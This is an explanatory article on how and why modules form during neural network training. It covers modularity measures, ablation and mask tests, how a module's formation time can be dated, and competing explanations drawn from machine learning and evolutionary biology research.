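# When and Why Modules Form During Neural Network Training, and What Predicting Their Timing Would Be Good For

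## What counts as a module, and how is one found?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers rather than on written rules. Nobody assigns jobs to its parts, but some networks develop modules during training. A module is a group of units or weights that does a distinguishable job, such as handling one task or one stage of a computation, and depends little on the rest of the network. Modules interest researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because they make a network easier to study one piece at a time. It also matters when a module appears during training and whether that time could have been predicted.

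### Training in brief

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. A neuron, the basic unit, multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, outputs zero when the sum is negative. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Most current language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

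Training usually begins with random weights. A loss function turns the network's errors on a batch of examples into a single number. Gradient descent then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that number, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. Each update is a training step, and a run may take thousands or millions of them. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, and possibly different modules.

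Regularisation is any addition to training that discourages some solutions. A weight penalty increases the loss as the weights get larger. The L2 penalty, or weight decay, uses the squares of the weights, and the L1 penalty uses their absolute values, which tends to push many weights to zero. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Pruning deletes weak connections, often in stages during training.

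### Modularity read from the weights

Structural modularity means strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. Its most common measure, Q, comes from the study of social and biological networks. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced it to judge how good a given division of a network is. Let *e* be the fraction of all edges that lie inside a group, and let *a* be the fraction of all edge ends that belong to nodes in that group. If edges fell without regard to the groups, a fraction *a*² of them would land inside by chance. Q adds up the excess over all groups:

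Q = Σ (*e* − *a*²)

Two triangles joined by a single edge have seven edges in total, three inside each triangle and one between them, so *e* is 3/7 for each triangle. Each triangle has half of the fourteen edge ends, so *a* is 1/2. Q is then 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Putting all six nodes into one group gives a Q of 1 − 1 = 0, so the trivial division does not score well. When the groups in a network aren't known in advance, an algorithm searches possible divisions for the one with the highest Q.

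In practice, networks with strong community structure score between about 0.3 and 0.7, according to Newman and Girvan. But a random network with 128 nodes and 1,024 links, which has no groups by design, still reaches 0.208 under the best division, according to *Comparing community structure identification*. The highest attainable Q also depends on the size of the network and the number of modules (*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, 2012), and one remedy is to rescale Q against comparable random networks. Fortunato and Barthélemy found in *Resolution limit in community detection* that maximising Q can overlook modules below a certain size, even when their boundaries are unambiguous, and that this size depends on the total number of links. Such a search might miss a circuit of a few attention heads in a large model.

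A second measure, the normalised cut or n-cut, divides the total weight of the connections leaving each group by the total weight of all connection ends in that group, then sums these fractions over the groups. Low values mean high modularity. Each triangle in the example has one leaving edge and seven edge ends, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) interprets the n-cut divided by the number of groups as a probability. If a group is picked at random, and then one of its connection ends is picked with probability proportional to weight, this is the chance that the connection leads out of the group, which is 1/7 in the example.

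Unlike Q, the n-cut does not account for chance, and the researcher must choose the number of groups in advance. Filan and colleagues used twelve. Their results on small image classifiers held up with four, seven or ten groups but not with two, where no network could be distinguished from chance. To account for chance, they shuffled the weights within each layer, recomputed the n-cut for 50 shuffled copies, and checked whether the trained network scored better. This comparison is especially useful during training because the spread of weight sizes changes, and a few weights that grow very large can improve the score without any real grouping.

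Both measures require a graph, so a neural network must first be converted into one. Filan and colleagues made each neuron a node and used the absolute value of each weight as the strength of the edge, which discards the signs of the weights and leaves out the biases. If one neuron sends the same signal to a distant group along two routes, one ending in a weight of +5 and the other in a weight of −5, the two contributions cancel, but the graph still shows two strong connections. Similarly, if a neuron's bias is so negative that it never fires, its weights still count in full. The choice of graph is a modelling decision, and clusters in the graph are evidence about the weights but not necessarily about the signals that pass through them.

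### Modularity read from behaviour

Functional modularity means that different parts of a network matter for different tasks. The most direct test is ablation, which means switching a component off, or replacing its output with something uninformative, and seeing what the network can no longer do. If removing a group of neurons ruins addition but not multiplication, that is some evidence that the group is an addition module. Removing any large group of neurons will do damage, so the test needs a control. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares the effect of ablating clusters of neurons with the effect of ablating random groups. It also compares clusters with random groups in a second test, which constructs an image that excites a whole cluster as strongly as possible. If one image can excite every neuron in the cluster, the neurons probably detect related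 things.

Ablation requires a candidate group, which learned weight masks can find. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, first train a network on its full task and freeze the weights. They then give every weight a probability of staying in the network, initially 0.9, and train only these probabilities on one subtask. A penalty pushes the probabilities towards zero, so weights that the subtask does not need drop out. Applying a cut-off at one half gives an on/off mask, and the weights it keeps are the module for that subtask. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights, which shows what the rest of the network can do without them.

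Csordás and colleagues used the method to separate two properties that people tend to expect modules to have together. Specialisation means that different functions use different weights, and reuse means that the same function uses the same weights wherever it occurs. To test for specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the answer, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for the two operations overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, so there was some specialisation, though perhaps too little to prevent interference between the tasks.

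In the second experiment, training produced the same adder twice instead of reusing one. The network had to perform the same addition on two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. A single adder could have served both, but the masks for the two pairs shared few weights. In the feedforward network (one where signals run straight from input to output), the mask for the first pair gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1%, which is chance level, on the other. Inverting the mask gave about 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing prevents reuse, because sharing an adder would require the network to bring both pairs into the same format and send each answer to the right place, while ordinary weights do the routing and the computing at once. Their experiments are stronger evidence that reuse failed than that routing is the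 reason.

A third family of tests groups units by their activity while the network runs. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), for example, computes Q on the table of correlations between neurons' activities and keeps this score separate from the structural one. However, correlation can group units that belong to different mechanisms. A network may use separate mechanisms to detect snow and skis in photographs, but their activity will still be correlated because snow and skis often appear together.

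Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) examined how much the choice of similarity measure matters in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. In each hidden layer, they scored the similarity of every pair of units in eight ways and searched for the grouping with the highest Q. Four of the scores are upstream measures of whether two units respond alike to the input, based on whether their activity varies together across images or whether the same pixel changes affect both. The other four are downstream measures of whether two units have similar effects on the output, or whether one unit's effect on the loss depends on the other's activity.

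The upstream scores produced similar groupings to one another, as did the downstream scores, but there was little agreement between the two families. For example, units that respond to the same pen stroke may push the network towards different answers. Lange and colleagues also ran the analysis on 500 untrained networks and found much of the agreement among downstream scores there, whereas the agreement among upstream scores appeared only with training. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that training has produced any structure, unless untrained networks lack that agreement. The networks were very small, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that digit recognition may not have a modular solution. Even so, a claim that a network's modules have formed should specify the similarity measure that defines them.

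For language models, a common shortcut is to compare lists of the neurons most important to each task. Researchers score each neuron's contribution to each task, often with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of an ablation. They then list the top scorers for each task and count low overlap between lists as functional modularity. If each list holds 1% of the neurons, two random lists would share about 1% of their entries, so the raw overlap again needs a baseline.

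### Does structure imply function?

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether the weights alone can reveal what each part of a network does. They built a network with two halves of 100 neurons each, with dense connections inside each half and an adjustable number between them. Each half receives one handwritten digit. If both digits are odd or both are even, the network should report the first; otherwise it should report the second. Each half therefore needs only one bit from the other, and could in principle specialise completely in its own digit.

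They measured specialisation in three ways. The first retrained a small readout to test which digit each half of the network could identify through a bottleneck of five neurons. The second learned a mask for each digit and counted the surviving weights in each half. The third checked whether a half's activity stayed the same when only the other half's digit changed. All three measures rose with structural modularity (Q), but mostly when Q was already high. Q cannot exceed 0.5 with two equal groups, and the readout and activity measures began to rise only above 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections remained. The mask measure rose from the start, but only slightly until Q was around 0.4. At Q = 0.35, which would be considered strong community structure in a social network, there was little or no specialisation.

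The figure of 0.49 is specific to this two-part network and should not be applied to others. The general warning seems sound, and newer work repeats it. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing weights into clusters lowered accuracy and failed to give the clusters meaningful roles. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Signals pass through several connections in a row, so even a few links between groups can create many indirect paths, and structural modules become functional ones only when signal paths stay within the groups. The paper proposes this as a hypothesis and does not show that it explains Béna and Goodman's result.

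### Modules, circuits and features

A feature is something a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curved edge here". It may correspond to one neuron but is often a pattern across many. A circuit is a small set of connected components that researchers have shown to carry out one identified computation. The best-known example in language models involves the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will come next.

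A circuit comes with an explanation of how it works, which a module doesn't need. A module does have to be fairly self-contained, whereas two circuits may share half their components. An induction circuit that nothing else uses is both a circuit and a module. If removing a group of neurons destroys a model's ability to do arithmetic, but nobody understands how those neurons do it, the group is a module but not yet a circuit.

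### Kinds of redundancy

A network has redundancy when two or more parts can do the same job, so removing one reduces performance only slightly. These parts can be related in at least three ways.

Units in the same group may be copies, with the same inputs, activity and effect. Lange and colleagues found something close to this in their MNIST networks. Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, with only minor changes in the number of groups, because units within a group became near-replicas. They had expected dropout to lower Q by spreading functions over many units. They acknowledge that this redundancy has little to do with what most people mean by a module. The result shows how redundancy can inflate a modularity score.

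A backup, by contrast, contributes little while the main part works and takes over when that part fails, so its role can't be seen in ordinary activity. Finally, two parts may reach the same answer by different routes, as when one recognises a French text from its accents and the other from its common words. Both are active, but their weights and activity look different. One can also fail while the other still works, as the first would on a French text without accents.

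All three can mislead researchers who remove only one part at a time. If either of two parts is enough to do a job, removing just one leaves performance unchanged, so neither seems to matter. Researchers have to remove both to discover what they do. The two adders of Csordás and colleagues are duplicates but not redundant, because each serves its own inputs and neither can replace the other.

### Dating a module

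The formation time of a module is the training step, or the number of tokens processed, at which a stated measure of the module crosses a stated threshold. The wording is pedantic for a reason. Imagine a run in which a researcher isolates the same group of neurons at every checkpoint and records the share *p* of single digits that the group gets right on its own. Let this share follow a smooth S-shaped curve, with *t* as the training step:

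*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − 5000)/1000))

Now let a second researcher score the same group on strings of ten digits and count only flawless strings. If errors are independent, that score is *p*¹⁰. The network and the run are identical, and the dates are these:

| Threshold | Single digits | Flawless strings of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | step 2,800 | step 6,350 |
| 50% | step 5,000 | step 7,630 |
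| 90% | step 7,200 | step 9,550 |

One researcher could date the module to step 2,800 and another to step 9,550, and both would be right by their own definitions. Different kinds of measure can diverge further. Béna and Goodman's three tests responded at different levels of structural modularity, so if Q rose slowly during training, the mask test would probably date specialisation earlier than the other two.

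The gap between checkpoints also adds error to a module's estimated formation time. If a checkpoint is saved every 4,000 steps, the 50% crossing at step 5,000 would show up only at step 8,000. A threshold set at half of the final value is awkward for forecasting because the final value is unknown until the run ends. And if a backup forms late in training, ablating the original part will hurt performance less, so a module dated by ablation can seem to disappear while the network still does the job as well as before.

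## Why would training produce modules at all?

Training lowers a network's loss, and nothing in the loss rewards modularity. If two groups of neurons have begun to handle separate tasks, any connection between them that reduces the loss will still grow, and a large network has many connections that might do so. Optimising a fixed objective should therefore erode the boundary between the groups, even when their tasks are unrelated.

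Modular solutions are also rare. A network that copies two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, through two hidden units to two outputs, without any ReLU, can give each number its own unit. It can also store the sum in one unit and the difference in the other, as long as the output weights undo the mixing. Nearly every setting of the four weights into the hidden units has output weights that make it work, but a modular solution needs two of the four to be exactly zero. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) makes the same point about larger networks, where modular solutions are a vanishingly small share of all solutions.

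Biologists faced this question first, because organisms are plainly modular. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (2009) sorts their explanations into two classes. Either modularity brings a direct advantage, such as robustness or faster adaptation, or it is a side effect, for example of gene duplication. The first class does not carry over easily to neural networks. Modular organisms can persist in an evolving population because their descendants adapt faster, but gradient descent adjusts a single network according to its current loss, so an advantage on future tasks has no effect on the present weights. Something in the data, the loss, the architecture or the available solutions must favour modules at the time they form.

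### Goals that vary by parts

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules form when goals keep changing but share the same subproblems. They called such goals modularly varying. Their experiments used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies the best networks in a population with random changes. In one experiment, each network had to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of a grid four pixels wide and two high. When the goal was always to detect a pattern on the left and one on the right, evolution produced non-modular networks. When the goal switched every few generations between requiring both patterns and requiring either one, the networks developed a module for each side and a small final part that combined their answers, so only the final part had to change at each switch.

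The proposed explanation is that modules reduce the search evolution has to do. If a change of goal affects only a module with a tenth of the weights, evolution has a tenth as many dimensions to explore. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later presented a model simple enough to solve with equations, which suggests how varying goals could both produce modules and speed up evolution.

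The original effect has been hard to reproduce. A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, rebuilt the neural-network experiment and got non-modular networks under both fixed and varying goals, across a wide range of mutation rates, selection strategies and population sizes. The team described the replication as only mostly failed because it had simplified the original method of choosing parents and had not yet tried a companion experiment on logic circuits. Still, an effect as general as the theory implies should survive small changes of method.

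The team suspected that the experiment had selected for the wrong thing. Switching repeatedly between the same two goals may favour a network fine-tuned to that one switch, which could need even fewer changes to make it than a modular network would. Modules would then help only when the goal changes in new ways. The team planned to test this with a large set of goals that share subtasks, never using the same goal twice. It could not yet rule out that its algorithm was unable to find modular solutions at all.

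Simulated gene networks add to the doubt. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) alternated the pattern of gene activity that networks had to produce, and modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters. It also did not increase when the changing pressure applied to only half of the target genes, which is closer to a goal that varies by parts.

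### A cost for connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed at "left and right" and selected networks for having few connections as well as for performance, because wiring in brains takes energy and space. After 25,000 generations, these networks had a modularity (Q) of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for networks selected on performance alone. When selection also favored few connections, the division with the highest Q separated the left inputs from the right inputs in 56% of runs, and two nodes solved the left and right subproblems perfectly in 39%. Neither happened in any run that selected on performance alone. The networks with fewer connections also performed better.

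Some of the rise in Q has nothing to do with the task. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (2016) examined 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, without evolving them or testing them on a task, and found that those with fewer connections were more modular. A connection cost therefore pushes the search toward sparser networks, where modularity is more common. The left–right split is better evidence than Q that the task shaped the modules, because the split matches the parts of the problem.

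These networks were tiny, and they evolved rather than learning by gradient descent. The closest common equivalent of the connection cost in gradient descent is the L1 penalty. Qian and colleagues applied it to a network with one hidden layer that had to copy four inputs, and the connections became sparse but not modular. This doesn't contradict the result of Clune and colleagues, because the task and the cost were both different. But it does show that removing connections is not always enough to produce modules, and that it also matters which connections remain.

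### Noise in the neurons

Qian and colleagues found that noise can produce modules if it grows with a neuron's activity, as it does in the brain. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four unrelated functions, each of a single input. During training, they added random noise to every hidden unit, with a variance proportional to |*h*|^α, where *h* is the unit's activity. With α = 0, the noise is additive and doesn't depend on activity. With α = 1, it resembles the Poisson noise of real neurons, and with α = 2, it is multiplicative. Each network separated into four groups of units with α = 1 and α = 2, but not with additive noise or no noise.

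The reason begins with how noise reaches the output. In a network with one hidden layer, let *W*ₖᵢ be the weight from hidden unit *i* to output *k*, and let σ be the noise strength. The expected squared error that the noise adds is

σ² Σ *W*ₖᵢ² |*h*ᵢ|^α

summed over all hidden units and outputs. Training with noise therefore penalises large weights on active units. With additive noise, the activity drops out and only the squared weights remain, which is ordinary weight decay.

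The copying network shows when this penalises mixing. Compare a solution that gives each number its own unit with one that stores (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2. For the input *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, the added errors in units of σ² are:

| Noise | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (α = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson-like (α = 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Multiplicative (α = 2) | 1 | 1 |

Only Poisson-like noise gives mixing a higher penalty, and only because one input is zero. If both inputs equal 1, the mixed solution has the lower penalty, at 1.41 against 2. This agrees with the simulations of linear networks by Qian and colleagues, in which multiplicative noise produced no modules and Poisson-like noise produced them when one input was active at a time. In networks with nonlinear units, multiplicative noise also produces modules. The equations for that case have no exact solution,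 so the claim rests on an approximation and on the simulations.

Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and added the expression itself to the loss, summed over layers. This weighted-activity penalty also produced modules. A penalty on activity alone did too, but it left some neurons permanently inactive. The weighted version avoids this because a neuron with tiny outgoing weights incurs almost no penalty and can become active again. Weight decay did not produce modules, but dropout did, because the disturbance from switching off a unit also grows with the unit's activity. Units whose output levels off for large inputs produced weaker modules than ReLU-like units.

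In a further test, the network mixed signals only where the task required it, which suggests that the penalty reveals structure in the task rather than simply imposing it. When the task required mixing two inputs before applying the functions, the first layer had three groups and the later layers had four. When the task required mixing at the end, the network kept four groups until its last layer.

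However, the method needs a lot of data. The network needs examples that differ in one input but are similar in the others to learn that an output does not depend on that input, and such examples become scarce as inputs are added. Qian and colleagues found that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of independent parts. If ten examples were enough for one part, four parts would need roughly 10,000 and eight parts 100 million. Stronger noise also made the modules clearer but raised the test error.

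Networks with modules built in from the start generalised much better. After training on two opposite quarters of a disc, they usually predicted the other two quarters correctly, while fully connected networks failed. But this benefit cannot explain why modules form during training, because training never computes a loss on the inputs where the benefit appears.

### Separable data and scarce resources

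Perhaps a network divides its work only when the work is divisible and no part can do all of it. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this on their earlier two-part digit network, with as few as 25 neurons in each part. A high Q again did not guarantee specialisation. At a Q of 0.4, about 70 of the 625 possible connections remain in each direction, enough for the two parts to become entangled.

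They then varied the data. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were so strongly correlated that one largely predicted the other. It grew stronger when one part received digits and the other received letters. Keeping two things separate has little benefit for a network if they always occur together.

The effect of scarcity depended on the wiring. When each part received its own digit, the number of connections between the parts mattered most, because the parts could exchange information only through them. When both parts received both digits, the number of neurons mattered instead. Specialisation was then weaker than with separate inputs, and appeared at around the size where one part could no longer recognise both digits. A narrow bottleneck before the output increased specialisation, probably because the output layer could then do less of the computation.

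Béna and Goodman found that accuracy fell as connections between the parts became scarcer. They also divided the network into parts themselves, so their experiments explain when existing parts take on different jobs, but not how separate parts would arise in a uniform network.

### Competition between groups of neurons

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* also starts with a layer divided into groups, often four, but makes the groups compete for inputs. It measures how strongly each group responds to an image and keeps only the strongest one active, so only that group learns from the image's classification error. One added loss term rewards a clear winner for each image, and another rewards even use of the groups across a batch. Without the second term, a group with a small early lead would win more images, learn more from them and eventually dominate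 the others.

On a set of 100 image classes, the winning group came to depend heavily on the class, even though the competition itself didn't use class labels. The mutual information between the winning group and the class was 0.65 with competition and 0.04 in an ordinary network. It would be zero if the two were unrelated, and its maximum with four groups is about 1.39. Competition lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Related classes, such as breeds of dog, shared a group roughly three times as often as expected by chance.

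The ablation results are less clear. In one hidden layer of the competitive network, removing a group lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points on the classes it usually won and by 11 on the others. But the ordinary network showed almost the same gap in that layer, with losses of 32 and 22 points. Competition had a clear advantage only in the next layer, where the gap was 18 points, compared with 7 in the ordinary network. These figures come from a single seed.

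Dense training kept the two loss terms but removed the competition, so every group stayed active. Which group was strongest still depended on the class, but the network performed poorly when only the strongest group was active at test time. The groups had specialised but still relied on one another. To become independent, they also had to work alone during training. Conversely, a network trained with competition in two layers did worse when all its groups were active, with an accuracy of 36%, compared with 59% with one active group per layer.

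The method fixes the number of groups in advance, and the experiments applied it to at most three layers of image classifiers. It has not yet produced a chain of modules through a whole network.

### Interference between tasks

When a network learns several tasks with the same weights, getting better at one can make it worse at another. Separate weights would avoid this, so learning many tasks might itself favour modules. Csordás and colleagues observed a partial separation of addition and multiplication, which would fit this account.

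*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) is relevant to the argument that interference produces modules, but it tests the reverse, whether modules reduce interference. In its simulations, organisms had to learn one set of associations in summer and another in winter. A connection cost made their networks more modular, and those networks learned faster in their first seasons and maintained higher performance over the years. Modularity was associated with less forgetting, but the connection cost had produced the modules, so the result doesn't show that interference alone would produce them.

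Gene networks provide more direct support. Modularity rose in simulations by Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, in which networks had to be able to produce two partly overlapping patterns rather than alternate between them. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* contrasts those earlier simulations with its own negative result. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) found a larger rise when random disturbances altered the networks' starting states. A link between modules may do damage only in some states, and disturbances make those states more frequent. Noise and interference may therefore reinforce each other, although gene networks that evolve by mutation differ greatly from networks that learn by gradient descent.

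### Degeneracy

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that modular solutions might occupy more of the space of possible weights, an explanation that needs no special training conditions. Their argument rests on degeneracy, the freedom to change a network's weights without changing what it computes. A free direction is a direction in which the weights can change this way.

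Near a solution, some weight settings have a loss that exceeds the minimum by less than a small amount ε. The argument starts with the volume of these settings. In the simplest case, *F* of the *N* weights can vary freely and the loss rises with the square of the others, so the volume is proportional to ε^((*N* − *F*)/2). At ε = 0.0001, one more free direction makes the volume about 100 times larger, if nothing else changes. The exponent is called the local learning coefficient, and this part of the argument is established mathematics.

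The next premise is that training tends to find solutions with a larger volume. Singular learning theory supports this, as the amount of data goes to infinity, for an idealised Bayesian learner that weighs every possible setting of the weights against the data. For gradient descent, it is an assumption. Real networks also learn from finite data and often stop short of a minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest adjustments, such as replacing the training loss with the distance from the trained network's own outputs and keeping ε finite, but how to choose ε is still an open problem.

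Modularity matters because it limits how much free directions can interfere with one another. If the loss is *w*₁²*w*₂² and both weights start at zero, changing either one alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. The perfect solutions form a cross, which is one-dimensional despite the two free directions. Two modules that share no variables cannot interfere in this way, since nothing in one affects the other. Bushnaq and colleagues show by calculation that the free directions of such modules add up in full, as long as the weights between the modules stay fixed at zero.

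Now let some variables in one module feed the other. A free direction in the first module is certain not to interfere only if it leaves those variables unchanged, so each variable adds a constraint. To account for the strength *w* of a link, Bushnaq and colleagues assume that the constraints are independent and that each would remove about the same number of free directions, γ, at full strength. The link then removes

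γ (1 − 2 log *w* / log ε)

free directions. With ε = 0.0001, a link of strength 1 removes γ, a link of strength 0.1 removes half as many, and a link of strength 0.01 removes none. They present the formula as a rough starting guess, because real constraints are rarely independent.

The argument has a gap because it omits the free directions that appear when the weights between modules can vary. In the copying network, these directions cancel the modular solution's advantage. The network has eight weights and must satisfy four conditions, so every solution has four free directions. In the modular solution, two of them lie within the modules, where doubling the weight into a unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged. The other two mix the units, and they are available only if the weights between modules can move away from zero. When all four are counted, the modular solution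 has no more freedom than any other. Nonlinear units remove much of this freedom to mix, so the example doesn't refute the argument for ordinary networks, but it shows that the omitted directions can determine whether modular solutions have an advantage.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the gap and claim only that modularity goes with greater degeneracy when all else is equal. They allow that non-modular solutions may be far more numerous, as Qian and colleagues say they are. A modular solution could have more volume than any single non-modular one but less than all of them combined. The argument gives a reason to look for the effect but doesn't prove that it exists.

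### Which pressures act on language models?

Ordinary language-model training creates some of these pressures. A model learns grammar, arithmetic, programming and dozens of languages from one mixture of text, so its tasks can interfere with each other and its data are partly separable. If the degeneracy argument holds, it applies to these models too.

Language model training mostly lacks varying goals. The text changes from batch to batch, but the model always predicts the next token, and no schedule replaces one subtask while holding the others fixed. The role of scarcity is harder to judge. A model has limited capacity for everything in its training data, which could encourage groups of neurons to specialise, but standard dense layers don't limit the connections between those groups.

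Although weight decay is common, it produced no modules in Qian and colleagues' experiments. Random batches make training noisy, but they disturb the weight updates rather than adding noise to each neuron in proportion to its activity. Dropout would come closer to adding that kind of noise, but only some training recipes use it. Researchers who want a connection cost or a weighted-activity penalty have to add one.

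Mixture-of-experts models have competition, which dense models lack. A router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and a balancing term usually keeps all the experts in use. The designers set the boundaries between experts in advance, so training determines only whether the experts learn different functions. In a dense model with no added penalty, the most likely sources of modules are the mixture of tasks and degeneracy, but none of these experiments can distinguish between the two.

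## Does pressure for redundancy produce modules?

Dropout produced modules in the networks of Qian and colleagues and raised Q in those of Lange and colleagues. A hypothesis posted on the online forum LessWrong, which its author calls exploratory, offers a general reason. Ant colonies constantly lose ants, so they keep all-rounders that can stand in for the specialists. Dropout makes neurons fail at random, so a network trained with it may also need parts that can cover for each other. The argument has four steps:

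1. Training with random failures rewards redundancy.
2. Redundant systems have to be modular.
3. Training with random failures therefore makes networks modular.
4. Modular networks generalise better, meaning that they do better on examples outside their training data, and this is why dropout helps.

The author expects the opposite without such pressure. Modules would become so specialised and interdependent that the boundaries between them would disappear.

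### What dropout rewards

A simple case supports the claim that dropout rewards redundancy. Suppose an output adds up the signals from a layer of hidden units. At each training step, dropout switches off each unit with probability one half and doubles the activity of the rest, which keeps the average the same. A unit with activity *h* and outgoing weight *W* then contributes either 0 or 2*Wh* instead of *Wh*, which adds *W*²*h*² to the expected squared error. If one unit carries a signal of size 1, the added error is 1. If *n* identical units each carry 1/*n* of the signal, each adds 1/*n*², for a total of 1/*n*. Ten copies therefore cut the added error to a tenth, which favors making copies whenever there are spare units.

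However, these are copies of neurons, whereas the hypothesis is about modules. Dropout switches off neurons independently, so a module of 100 neurons would usually lose about 50 of them, and would lose all 100 about once in 10³⁰ steps. This favors spreading each job over more neurons, but barely favors building a second module as a backup. The LessWrong post addresses this problem by arguing that modules contain smaller modules, down to single neurons, so the same principle applies at every level. But the chance of losing a whole module falls rapidly as modules grow, and so does the benefit of a backup.

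Pressure for redundancy could even make a network less modular. In the discussion below the post, a reader suggested that dropout might penalise connections, because a silent neuron affects fewer later neurons when it has fewer connections. The author accepted the possibility but replied that dropout could also have the opposite effect, since extra connections could protect a neuron against the loss of one critical input. The calculation above supports this reply. A unit that relies on ten copies needs ten incoming connections instead of one, and if some of the copies belong to another group, their connections to the unit cross the boundary between groups.

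### The clusterability experiments

The main empirical support for the hypothesis comes from Filan and colleagues, who used the n-cut to measure how clusterable small networks are. Trained networks were typically more clusterable than networks with random starting weights, and often more clusterable than shuffled copies of themselves, which is the stricter comparison. Results were similar for pruned networks, whose shuffled copies had just as many missing connections, so sparsity alone could not explain the difference.

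In a 2020 version of the study, which their 2021 paper replaced, Filan and colleagues also reported that small networks were much more modular when trained with dropout. The hypothesis starts from this observation, but there are at least two other explanations for it. One is the near-replicas that Lange and colleagues found. The other is the activity-dependent disturbance that Qian and colleagues described, in an account that doesn't mention redundancy.

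Merging near-identical units and scoring the network again could separate these explanations. If the dropout network then scored no better than an ordinary one, copies would account for the whole effect. If it still scored better, the groups would be more than collections of copies, but something other than redundancy might have produced them.

The clusters in the weights seem to have some functional meaning. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* found that they were more likely than random groups of neurons to be important to the network's performance, although the average cluster was not always more important than the average random group. Neurons in the same cluster also tended to respond to the same image features, but not to the same class labels. A typical cluster may therefore help identify several classes rather than just one.

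### Redundancy without separate parts

Redundant systems don't have to be modular. An error-correcting code, for example, protects a message by adding extra symbols that let the receiver reconstruct missing ones. To protect the numbers 3 and 5, a sender can add their sum and transmit 3, 5 and 8. If the 3 is lost, the receiver can recover it by subtracting 5 from 8. The message survives the loss of any one of the three numbers, even though none is a copy of another and the 8 depends equally on the 3 and the 5.

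Codes can also use less capacity than copies. To protect 100 numbers against the loss of any one, a network could copy them all, which takes 100 extra symbols, or store their sum, which takes one. A single sum does not protect against several losses at once, so a network trained with heavy dropout would need a stronger code and a way to decode it. Still, the savings give a network with limited capacity a reason to mix signals that a modular network would keep apart.

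Dropout itself does not always favour the separate arrangement. Take the separate and mixed versions of the copying network from the previous section, and let each hidden unit fail half the time. For the input *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, the formula *W*²*h*², added up over all units and outputs, gives these errors:

| Hidden units | Separate signals | Mixed signals |
|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1 | 1 |
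| Two copies of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Duplicating the units halves the error in both versions, and keeping the signals apart brings no further benefit. The same is true for every other input. Dropout here favors redundancy but not modules. Multiplicative noise also produced modules only when the units were nonlinear, so the nonlinearity contributes something that redundancy alone does not.

### Spare units without dropout

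Networks can develop redundancy without dropout. *Removable and/or Repeated Units Emerge in Overparametrized Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) found plenty of it in ordinary image classifiers, in the form of removable units, which can be switched off without changing the network's answer, and repeated units, whose activity is highly correlated with that of other units.

A unit can be a copy of another without being removable, or removable without being a copy, and neither property alone makes it redundant. Suppose two identical units have an activity of 1 and outgoing weights of 5.5 and −4.5, so together they contribute 1. Switching off the first leaves −4.5 and switching off the second leaves 5.5, so neither is removable. Conversely, a unit unlike any other is removable if its outgoing weights are all zero, but it has no function that another unit could take over.

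In *Frivolous Units*, the final version of the study, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) varied the width of networks from a quarter to four times the standard size. They estimated the number of removable units by switching off random units until a fifth of the network's answers changed. They also broadened the definition of repeated units to include any unit whose activity is a weighted sum of other units' activity. The 8 in the message above would count under this definition, although it is not a copy of the 3 or the 5.

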